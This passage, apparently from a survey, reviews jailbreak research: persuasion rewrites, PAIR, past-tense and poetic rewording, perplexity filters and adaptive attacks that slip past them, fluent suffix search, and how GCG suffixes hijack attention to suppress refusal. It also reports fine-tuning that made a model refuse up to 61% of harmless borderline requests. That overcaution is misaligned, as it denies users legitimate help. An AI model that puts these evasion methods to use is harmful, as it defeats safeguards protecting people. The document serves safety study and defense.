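Persuasion is harder to assign to one failure. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to logic or to authority, and fine-tuned a model to rewrite harmful requests using any of them. They tried all 40 techniques on each of 50 requests in up to ten rounds, or up to 400 prompts per request. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave a highly harmful answer to at least 92% of the requests. This shows that at least one persuasive wording usually worked, but not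 that a typical one would. Two Claude models complied with none of the requests in a three-round test.

Persuasive rewrites might work because the persuasive cue strengthens the model's tendency to help, which would be a case of competing objectives, or because the rewritten request looks unlike anything in the safety training. Zeng and colleagues changed the whole wording of each request, so their results fit both explanations.

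Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) did better in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* by pairing each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. The models complied with requests about making regulated drugs 35.3% of the time with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so 35.3% isn't a typical compliance rate. The increase is good evidence that social cues affect compliance beyond any effect of unfamiliar wording. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the prompt presented the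 person asking as a sister instead of a stranger.

The largest average increase, from 47% to 83%, came from getting the model to agree to a milder request first. Meincke and colleagues interpret this as the human tendency to stay consistent with earlier commitments. But the model also had its own helpful answer in its context, which the control lacked, and it may just have continued the pattern.

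### Rewriting by another model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which automates the way people revise handwritten jailbreaks after each refusal. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model uses the exchange and the score to write a new prompt. PAIR used at most 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. Of 100 requests to each model, it succeeded on 88 for Vicuna, 48 for GPT-4, 4 for Llama 2 and none for Claude 2.

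PAIR is a method for finding attacks, which can exploit either failure. Chao and colleagues gave the attacker three kinds of instructions, based on role-play, logic and authority, and role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, so trying many different starting points helped more than refining each one at length.

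### Changing the tense

Some jailbreaks need no pretext. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people had done such things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording, and 88% when the researchers made 20 attempts at each request. With 20 attempts, the rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. GPT-4 judged the answers for these figures, and a stricter judge put GPT-4o at 65% instead of 88%. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview reached 78%, though its answers were often less specific.

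Putting a request in the past tense also changes the question slightly, so the attack's success may not be only a gap in coverage. History students normally ask how people did things, and the attack worked best when general knowledge was enough for an answer. The future tense was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may have included more requests about the future, or that models treat questions about the past as more innocent. If the second explanation is right, the models have learned a reasonable distinction but apply it too broadly.

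The researchers then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They also mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data to keep the model from refusing everything.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless borderline requests refused |
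|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This tests mismatched generalization directly. After fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples, the model refused past-tense requests it had never seen, so the attack probably worked because the original safety training lacked such examples. But the model also refused many more of the harmless requests in the last column, which covered the same topics as the harmful ones. It may have partly learned to avoid those topics rather than to recognize harm in any tense.

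### Has safety training become broader?

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse and sent both versions to 25 models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 8% of the plain requests and 43% of the poems. The rate for poems was 72% on DeepSeek's models, 9% on OpenAI's and 5% on Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to the poems than to the plain requests. A gap this large in most models suggests that mismatched generalization was still common in 2025, after developers had had several years to fix it, but it is evidently avoidable.

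Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable to the poems. GPT-5 answered 6.1% of them unsafely, compared with 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, perhaps because a larger model understands metaphors better. But among OpenAI's open-weight models, the smaller gpt-oss-20b answered 23% unsafely, compared with 9% for gpt-oss-120b. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found no significant link between size and robustness, but it tested only seven models and could easily have missed one.

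In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) examined why verse works as an attack. They added and removed poetic devices in 30 pairs of poems and prose requests to Qwen3-14B. Adding rhyme turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the writer had replaced an explicit word with a milder one to make the rhyme. Moving the explicit words from the prose into the poems changed the outcome more consistently than any poetic device did. The sample is small, but the results suggest that refusals depend partly on particular words.

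*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing harmless text. Models refused harmless phrases taken from harmful training requests, but did so less often the more the wording differed from the original. Narrow refusal training may even weaken refusals of other unsafe prompts. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a model refused 59% of the unsafe prompts in a separate test before it was fine-tuned to give psychologically informed refusals, and 17% afterward.

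*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, so refusals should fail on unfamiliar combinations of familiar attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, one framing technique succeeded 14.3% of the time, and a combination of three succeeded 71.4%.

This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The study used 70 requests in seven categories, and the reported rates correspond to one and five of the seven categories, so they may count categories in which the attack worked rather than individual answers. One pair of techniques did as well as all three together. Shida and colleagues didn't compare the model with a version trained without reinforcement learning, so they can't attribute the failure to that kind of training. They explain the failure by saying that several tasks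 at once overload the model's safety reasoning, but they didn't measure any overload.

In the broadest recent test, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
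| Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search, a branching relative of PAIR | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The fixed disguises, which include updated versions of several 2023 attacks, have almost stopped working on the two models tested against them. Attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt still work. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the most vulnerable to persuasion, although Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may explain some of the difference. Fable 5's advantage under tree search came largely from giving no reply to many prompts. Among the prompts that did get a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8.

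Obfuscated requests still work on some other developers' models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested five kinds of attack on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Obfuscated requests had the highest success rate, at 62.3%, though the judge rated few of the answers as harmful.

### Does the account predict anything?

"Competing objectives" can explain the result of any single jailbreak after the fact. Researchers can attribute a success to a stronger drive to help, or a failure to a stronger drive to be safe, because nobody measured either drive beforehand. To test the account, they have to compare prompts or models that differ in a way that should matter if the account is correct.

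Some of these comparisons have supported the proposed explanations. Reversing the instructions removed their effect, as expected if they work through a conflict with safety. Encoded requests failed on a model that didn't understand them, which fits the explanation that they work because the model understands them. Adding the missing training examples closed the gap for the past tense, as it should if their absence caused the gap. Input-space brittleness alone does not predict any of these results.

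The account is much worse at predicting where the gaps will be. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, although a foreign language looks much further from the training examples than a change of tense. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly across languages but differently across tenses. This may be true, but they offered the explanation after finding the gap.

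The two failures are also hard to tell apart by how developers fix them. Wei and colleagues attributed competing objectives to the training objective and said more data and scale would not resolve the problem. Yet Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks in 2023, apparently because it had been trained against them, and role-play templates rarely worked on the newer models Franco tested. If extra examples are enough to stop an attack, mismatched generalization explains the attack at least as well as competing objectives does. But the conflict between objectives may remain, so that attackers only have to find another way to trigger it. That would fit the continued success of persuasion and automated rewriting.

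GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might, which would give safety training another ability to cover. The near-zero success of encodings and ciphers on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't refute this prediction, because they expected new gaps only where safety training failed to keep up. A fair test would need a kind of text that a model understands well and that its developer never used in safety training. Poetry may have been such a test for many models in 2025, and most of them failed it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models mostly passed, but outsiders can't tell without the training data whether their safety training had generalized to verse or had already included it.

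## How well do perplexity filters tell attacks from ordinary text?

GCG's suffixes look unlike anything a person would type, and perplexity filters take advantage of this. Before the chatbot answers, the filter scores the prompt with a language model and blocks it if its perplexity is above a threshold. The scoring model can be much weaker than the chatbot, because it only has to recognize ordinary text.

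Lowering a perplexity filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts, which are false positives. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

### Whole prompts and windows

The simplest filter scores the whole prompt at once, which can hide a strange suffix behind a long ordinary request. Call a token's negative log-probability its surprise, so that perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. Suppose a prompt has 80 tokens of ordinary English with an average surprise of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average surprise of 9. The English alone has a perplexity of e³, or about 20, and the suffix alone has a perplexity of e⁹, or about 8,100. The average surprise of the whole prompt is

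(80 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 100 = 4.2

so its perplexity is e⁴·², or about 67. A threshold of 1,000 would catch the suffix by itself but not the prompt that contains it. With 380 tokens of English instead of 80, the score would fall to about 27, which is hardly different from clean text.

A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches of the prompt and using the highest score. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) defines the score as

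PPLmax = maxⱼ exp( −(1/w) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where the sum covers the w tokens starting at position j. If w is 10, some windows lie entirely inside the suffix and score about 8,100, however long the request is. But taking the highest score also makes harmless prompts look worse. One pasted line of code or an unusual surname can push a window over the threshold, even if the rest of the prompt is plain English.

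### Detecting GCG

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 harmless ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the real attacks were above 200. The other GCG prompts still ended in the row of exclamation marks from which GCG starts, and scored below 18 because a repeated symbol is easy to predict.

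Some harmless prompts had perplexity scores ten times higher than those of the attacks. Many were single words or short phrases, and the highest-scoring ones contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A threshold alone therefore caused too many false positives. Alon and Kamfonas did better with a classifier that also used prompt length. This helped because a GCG prompt contains a full request as well as a suffix, which makes it longer than many of these harmless prompts.

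On prompts held back for testing, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks. Judging by the published scores, it wrongly flagged at most a handful of roughly 26,000 harmless prompts, though most of these came from curated datasets, and real users' prompts are probably messier. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a whole-prompt filter and one with ten-token windows on five small chat models, including Vicuna. Each model scored the prompts sent to it. They set each threshold at the highest score of any plain request in AdvBench, so that the filter would never block one of those requests. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of GCG prompts on one model and none on the other four, and the windowed filter let through none on any model.

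The false positives were a bigger problem. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter blocked an average of 6.3% of harmless prompts. The windowed filter blocked an average of 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. If one prompt in 1,000 were a GCG attack, a filter that caught every attack and blocked 8.9% of everything else would flag about 89 harmless prompts for each attack. Jain and colleagues call blocking harmless prompts at such rates untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defenses instead of rejecting them.

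A much more lenient filter can still stop GCG. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the scoring model with a table of how often each pair of tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. The estimated probability of token b after token a is simply

p(b | a) = count(a b) / count(a)

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The filter scores windows of eight tokens, and its threshold lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. Across ten models, it cut GCG's average success rate from 28% to about 1%. It also stopped PRS, a stronger attack that combines a searched suffix with a ready-made template, cutting its success rate from 89% to zero.

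The 99.9% figure applies mainly to English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests into other languages, the filter blocked one of the 300 requests in English, 38% in French, 69% in Finnish and none in Korean or Chinese. The filter ignores meaning, so harmless questions in Finnish would presumably be blocked about as often. The researchers attribute much of the variation to how complex a language's word forms are, and note that tokenizers designed for English make the problem worse.

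### Why readable attacks pass

A role-play prompt or a false pretext passes a perplexity filter because it resembles what people ordinarily write. If another language model writes the attack, as in PAIR, the prompt's perplexity is likely to be low because that model chose words to which it assigned high probability. Harmful content doesn't raise perplexity much either. A plain request for help with a crime is ordinary English, and developers rely on the chatbot to refuse it.

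Recent tests confirm that perplexity filters miss readable attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of readable attacks at any of five thresholds, and all 346 successful jailbreaks got through. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), three readable attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, including PAIR, succeeded 57%, 76% and 45% of the time, and adding a perplexity filter did not change these rates.

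Results vary more for prompts that an optimizer has made fluent. Two different attacks are called AutoDAN, and both aim for fluent text. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), prompts based on AutoDAN had perplexities from 12 to 270, within the range of about 6 to 320 for plain requests, while most prompts based on GCG scored above 6,000. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) removed the 20% of attack prompts with the highest perplexity, which left 1,038 prompts from AutoDAN and 213 from GCG.

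The windowed filter in *LatentBreak* (2025) cut the success rates of both AutoDAN and GCG to near zero. An attack that substituted words within the request, without adding a suffix, kept much of its success. The eight-token filter of Boreiko and colleagues had a milder effect on the genetic-algorithm version of AutoDAN, reducing its average success rate from 22% to 16%. Automated methods may leave occasional odd phrases in otherwise fluent text, which averaging perplexity over the whole prompt would hide.

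A filter might still catch readable attacks that aren't fluent, such as Base64 requests. Alon and Kamfonas suggest trying their classifier on these but didn't do so.

### Attacks designed with the filter in mind

The detection rates for GCG come from attacks that didn't take the filter into account. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, give a better idea of how long a defense will last.

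Jain and colleagues gave GCG a second goal, low perplexity, but the search couldn't achieve both goals. As they put more weight on low perplexity, the success rate fell below that of plain harmful requests with no suffix. Attacks that remained slightly effective almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The researchers found this surprising, because attackers in computer vision usually overcome such defenses easily. They cautioned that better methods for searching text might change the result.

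Boreiko and colleagues reached a different conclusion two years later. They adapted five attacks to their word-pair filter, and the two that had relied most on gibberish remained the most successful. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate fell from 28% for the original attack without the filter to 24% for the adapted attack against it, and PRS's fell from 89% to 82%. PAIR, which is already fluent, stayed at 13%. The filter therefore stops attackers who don't know about it but only slightly reduces the success of those who adapt to it.

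The adapted suffixes passed the filter, though a person would still call them gibberish. The threshold was so lenient that a string only slightly less strange than usual could pass. Against Llama-2-7B, the median perplexity of the PRS suffixes fell from about 784,000 to about 56,000, measured with Llama 2 itself in eight-token windows.

A stricter threshold makes more difference. When Boreiko and colleagues set the filter to pass 95% of ordinary text instead of 99.9%, PRS's success rate on Llama-2-7B was about 25% at most. On the same 50 requests, it had been about 62% at the more lenient setting and 90% with no filter. But the stricter filter would also block one harmless text in 20, close to the level that Jain and colleagues considered unacceptable.

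A filter may seem stronger than it is if testing it takes a lot of computation. Adapting PRS to a filter that used Llama 2 for scoring took about 4.5 times as much computation as adapting it to the word-pair filter, but both attacks ended at 62%. A researcher with less computation available might have stopped early and concluded that the Llama 2 filter was safer.

### Fluent attacks from an optimizer

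In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) searched for suffixes that both make a compliant answer likely and read as natural text. (This is not the AutoDAN that uses a genetic algorithm.) They used a perplexity filter that scores only the suffix, with a threshold that flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. They optimized each suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 25 others. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded 96.4% of the time without the filter and never with it, while AutoDAN succeeded 88% of the time with or without it.

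The AutoDAN suffixes had an average perplexity of 12 on Vicuna, compared with about 288,000 for GCG. The median for ordinary user prompts was 126, so the attacks were more predictable than most of what people type. To bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts. No threshold can fix this, because one low enough to catch the attacks also flags every ordinary prompt with higher perplexity.

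Zhu and colleagues rewarded only compliance and fluency, but many of the resulting suffixes resembled jailbreaks that people write. Some moved the request into a fictional setting or a foreign language, and others added detailed formatting instructions. The researchers connect these strategies with mismatched generalization and competing objectives. A search that has to produce fluent text seems to exploit the same two failures that human attackers do, even though it started with no examples of their work.

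In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write a fluent suffix for any harmful request. Their comparison of GCG with Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN on six models is the broadest measure of how much fluency lowers an attack's success rate. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded in one attempt, first with a separate suffix for each request and then with a single suffix for all new requests.

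| Model | GCG, separate suffixes | AutoDAN, separate suffixes | GCG, single suffix | AutoDAN, single suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.1 | 92.7 | 36.7 | 63.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 95.4 | 80.3 | 29.4 | 23.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 91.2 | 46.2 | 51.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 100 | 100 | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.7 | 20.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When each request had its own suffix, fluent suffixes succeeded 0 to 15 percentage points less often than gibberish ones. When a single suffix was used for all requests, fluent suffixes were not consistently worse, and on Vicuna-7B the fluent suffix did far better. In Zhu and colleagues' own version of the single-suffix test, however, fluent suffixes succeeded 4.5 to 8.4 points less often, so the advantage may depend on details of the search. When they optimized a suffix on just one request, AutoDAN's fluent suffixes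 worked on 77.6% of new requests to Vicuna and GCG's gibberish suffixes on 44%. Requiring fluency may leave the search less room to overfit to one request.

The results for Llama 2 are the hardest to interpret. A single GCG suffix succeeded 1% of the time in these experiments and 84% of the time in those of Zou and colleagues, so something other than fluency must make a large difference. AdvPrompter's fluent suffixes succeeded on 12.5% of new requests to Llama 2 in one attempt and on 46.1% within ten. This shows that fluent suffixes can work on a model that resists most attacks, but the comparison with GCG isn't a fair test of fluency, because AdvPrompter could fit its suffix to each request.

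All of these figures come from searching for stock refusal phrases, which overstates the attacks' success. Paulus and colleagues found that a stricter judge lowered the rates by 10–15% but did not change how the attacks ranked.

### Low-perplexity suffixes on newer models

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, tested 13 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They searched for suffixes made of text to which the model assigns high probability, and compared them with GCG suffixes and random characters. They used eight suffixes per method for each model family, and counted an attack as successful if any of the eight worked. The filter measured the perplexity of the whole prompt and blocked any prompt that scored above 1,000.

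| Suffixes | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Low-perplexity | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% |

The random characters are as meaningless as the GCG suffixes, but the filter hardly affected them. One example had a perplexity of 871 by itself, while the GCG examples ranged from about 18,000 to 689,000. A filter tuned to catch GCG won't necessarily catch other nonsense. Li and Liu note that scoring only the suffix might close some of the gap, but they didn't test this.

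Random characters succeed so often because the researchers added a short affirmative phrase in plain English to every suffix. With one attempt, this phrase alone succeeded on an average of 35% of requests across the 13 models. Putting a GCG suffix before it left the average at 35%, and putting random characters there lowered it to 33%. The phrase may already produce the affirmative opening that GCG suffixes are designed to produce. If so, a few readable words can replace most of the gibberish's effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG, because the researchers made its suffixes on the smallest model in each family and reused them on the others. But the suffixes added little even on two of the small models used to make them, raising the phrase's success rate by 7 points on one and lowering it by 8 on the other.

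With eight attempts, the low-perplexity suffixes did best mainly because different suffixes failed on different requests. Li and Liu also produced them with two search methods and several objectives, while the GCG suffixes differed only in their random starting points. The low-perplexity suffixes' lead therefore doesn't show that fluency itself makes a suffix stronger.

A filter that judges the answer's meaning treats the two kinds of suffix much more alike. Li and Liu ran the models' answers through Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It reduced the success rate from 64.7% to 8.5% for GCG and from 76.9% to 17.5% for the low-perplexity suffixes. It blocked about half of all answers from each kind of suffix. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Llama Guard 3 cut PAIR's success rate from 57% to 24%, while the perplexity filter had no effect.

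### Is the strangeness necessary?

If fluent strings work as well as gibberish, the unreadability of a GCG suffix is a by-product of the search, and the suffix may work for reasons unrelated to its strangeness. But if attacks succeed much less often when they have to be fluent, strangeness itself helps them work, which would support input-space brittleness as an explanation.

A failed search for fluent attacks is weak evidence for brittleness, because the search may have missed attacks that exist. Jain and colleagues couldn't make GCG's suffixes fluent without ruining the attack. About a month later, Zhu and colleagues reached 88% success on Vicuna with fluent suffixes, so such suffixes must have existed when GCG failed to find them. This is not surprising, since fluent text is a tiny fraction of all possible strings.

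Finding a fluent suffix that breaks a model shows that an attack doesn't have to look strange to work. But the fluent suffix could succeed through a pretext, while a gibberish suffix succeeds on the same model through some quirk of the network. We would expect equal success rates if both worked the same way, but equal rates don't prove that they do.

The results for Vicuna, Guanaco, Mistral and Falcon favor the by-product reading, since making the attacks fluent lowered their success rate by at most 15 points and often by much less. Vicuna's result is the most informative of these because the model answered only 4% of the test requests with no attack. Pythia's result is little evidence either way, because it answered 84% of the requests with no attack and almost any suffix would have looked successful.

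Results on the newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models support the same conclusion. On average, Li and Liu's low-perplexity suffixes did at least as well as GCG. Their advantage was largest on Qwen2.5-72B, one of the most resistant models, where they succeeded 37.9% of the time with eight attempts, while neither GCG nor random characters exceeded 5%.

Llama 2 is the main exception. In the comparison by Paulus and colleagues, fluency lowered GCG's success rate by only about 3 points, but both attacks were weak. PRS was strong enough to show a larger effect. Its success rate fell from 90% to 62% and then to about 25% as Boreiko and colleagues tightened the filter, and even the adapted suffixes that passed were far from ordinary English. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that readable attacks on Llama 2 remained a challenge for AutoDAN. Better searches might find fluent suffixes that work as well,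 but current evidence suggests that strange text makes attacks on this model more effective.

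## How does a gibberish suffix suppress refusal inside the model?

Researchers can't tell from success rates whether gibberish and fluent suffixes work the same way. If they have a model's weights, they can look for more direct evidence by recording its activations during an attack, changing some of them and checking whether the model still complies.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a model's refusal direction from two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

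r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Averaging cancels out most of what is specific to each request, such as its topic, and leaves what the harmful requests have in common. Each layer has its own difference, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusals best.

This direction might merely accompany refusal without causing it. To find out, the researchers removed it from the activations while the model was running. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of one, removing it from an activation vector x gives

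x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For example, if r̂ were (0, 1, 0), the vector (4, 7, 2) would become (4, 0, 2). In 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and did little damage to their general abilities. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse even harmless requests.

### What happened when a suffix was present

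Arditi and colleagues then gave Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model, harmful requests followed by an optimized gibberish suffix. The suffix reduced the strength of the refusal direction at the end of the prompt to about the level of a harmless request. A random suffix left it high, so the drop came from something specific to the optimized suffix and not just from the presence of strange text.

To explain the drop, they looked at the model's attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and uses the weights to mix information from them into the token's activations. The rest of the network processes each token separately, so a suffix can affect later tokens only through attention.

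The researchers identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally put most of their attention weight on the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, much of that weight shifted to the suffix. The heads then had less information about the request to pass on, which would explain the weaker refusal signal. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one suffix on one small model.

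An attack can succeed even when some of the refusal signal remains. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) converted the activations at each layer of Llama-2-7B into a ranking of likely first words for the answer. On plain harmful requests, refusal words were prominent from the middle layers onward. With one GCG prompt, "Sure" and "Sorry" both appeared among the top five candidates, and affirmative words ranked above refusal words only in the last few layers.

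### Blocking the route from the suffix

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, examined the role of attention on a much larger scale. The researchers ran GCG 300 times on Gemma2-2B, a small Google chat model, targeting a single request in each run. They collected about 1,200 suffixes, including some from intermediate steps of the search, and tried each suffix on 741 harmful requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts in total. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted grades of at least 0.65 as successes.

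Chat software separates the user's message from the answer with a few chat-template tokens, which are the last tokens the model processes before it chooses its first word. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped these tokens from attending to the suffix by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer. Nearly all the attacks then failed, but they failed only occasionally when the researchers instead blocked the suffix's direct influence on the answer's tokens.

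The first result is not very surprising. If the template tokens can't receive information from the suffix, they receive little besides a plain harmful request, which the model normally refuses. The second result is more informative because it shows that the suffix can have most of its effect before the model begins its answer.

The researchers also tested whether activations at the template tokens were enough to make a failed attack succeed. They paired each of 300 failed attacks with a successful attack on the same request. While the model processed the failed prompt, they replaced the attention outputs at its template tokens with those from the successful attack. The model then complied in most cases, although the prompt still contained the suffix that had failed. The success rate rose slightly when they also replaced the outputs at the first few tokens of the answer.

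This method, called patching, shows that what happens at the template tokens is usually enough to cause a jailbreak. It is weaker evidence about the suffix's own contribution, because the copied outputs contain everything that attention brought in, including information from the request. They may also already encode that the model will comply. The blocking experiment partly addresses this problem, because it removed only what came from the suffix.

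### More than a forced opening

The simplest explanation of GCG's success is that the suffix forces the model to open with an affirmative phrase, and the model continues from there. If so, a suffix should add nothing when the attacker can supply that opening directly (prefilling).

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that most of their GCG suffixes helped even when they prefilled the model's answer with the affirmative opening that GCG suffixes are optimized to produce. With that opening in place, attacks generally succeeded more often with a GCG suffix than with a row of exclamation marks.

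They then repeated the blocking experiment with the opening prefilled. For most suffixes, cutting off the template tokens still made more than 60% of the previously successful attacks fail. The effect was smaller than without prefilling, so forcing the opening is probably part of why a suffix works. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a model can still refuse after promising to help, as happened in some of the failed GCG attacks.

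The search found this wider effect even though its loss covers only the opening words, possibly because weakening the influence of the harmful request is an effective way to make an affirmative opening likely. The search would then tend to select suffixes that do this, and their effect would last beyond the opening.

### Measuring dominance

Attention weights are an imperfect measure of influence, because a head can put a large weight on a token that contributes very little information. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output itself. Let Yᵢ be the contribution from token i to the last template token at a given layer, added up over all the heads, and let Y be the sum of these contributions over all tokens. The dominance score of a group of tokens T is

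D(T) = ( Σᵢ Yᵢ · Y ) / ‖Y‖²

where the sum covers only the tokens in T. Suppose that the suffix contributes (3, 0), the request contributes (0, 1) and nothing else contributes. The total is (3, 1), whose squared length is 10. The suffix's score is (3 × 3 + 0 × 1) / 10 = 0.9 and the request's is 0.1. The scores for all parts of the prompt always add up to 1.

In one example, the request's contribution to the last template token faded from about layer 7 of 26, and the GCG suffix dominated that token after layer 15. The researchers call this hijacking. A row of exclamation marks after the same request did not have this effect.

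They then compared GCG suffixes with other kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests, averaging the scores over the upper half of the layers. The other kinds included random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that demanded an affirmative opening. The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of any of these groups. Successful GCG attacks also reduced the request's contribution much more.

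This is some evidence that a GCG suffix isn't just a garbled version of a readable instruction. If it were, we might expect a readable demand for the same opening to have similar dominance. But the difference may be one of degree. The handwritten jailbreaks also had fairly strong dominance, and when the researchers started GCG's search from one of them instead of from exclamation marks, it usually found suffixes that worked on more requests.

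The dominance score measures how much a suffix contributes but not what that contribution represents. *From Stories to Features* (2026) investigated this using a set of directions for named concepts. It used a faster variant of GCG and compared activations at the last template token with and without the suffix. Across several models, some of the largest shifts were toward concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming the model that scores answers during training.

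The suffix therefore appears to do more than mask the request. But activations that represent "generating harmful content" may rise only because the model is about to comply. An experiment that changed these activations directly would better test whether they help cause compliance.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

GCG optimized each suffix for one request, but most suffixes in the Gemma2 experiments worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

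To see whether dominance was related to universality, they selected 350 suffixes and averaged each one's dominance over a set of requests. The rank correlation between the two was highest in the later-middle layers, reaching 0.55 at layer 20. A correlation of 1 would mean that dominance and universality ranked the suffixes identically. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 at layer 21, based on 100 suffixes. The most universal suffixes consistently had very high dominance, but correlations of this size leave much of the variation unexplained.

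More universal suffixes had higher dominance even when the analysis included only prompts that the model refused despite the suffix. This suggests that their higher dominance is not simply a side effect of succeeding more often. The check was needed because compliance could itself look different inside the model.

A modified search rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix as well as an affirmative opening. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This gives better evidence than the correlation did that hijacking helps a suffix work on new requests, though insufficient hijacking was evidently not the main limit on Qwen2.5.

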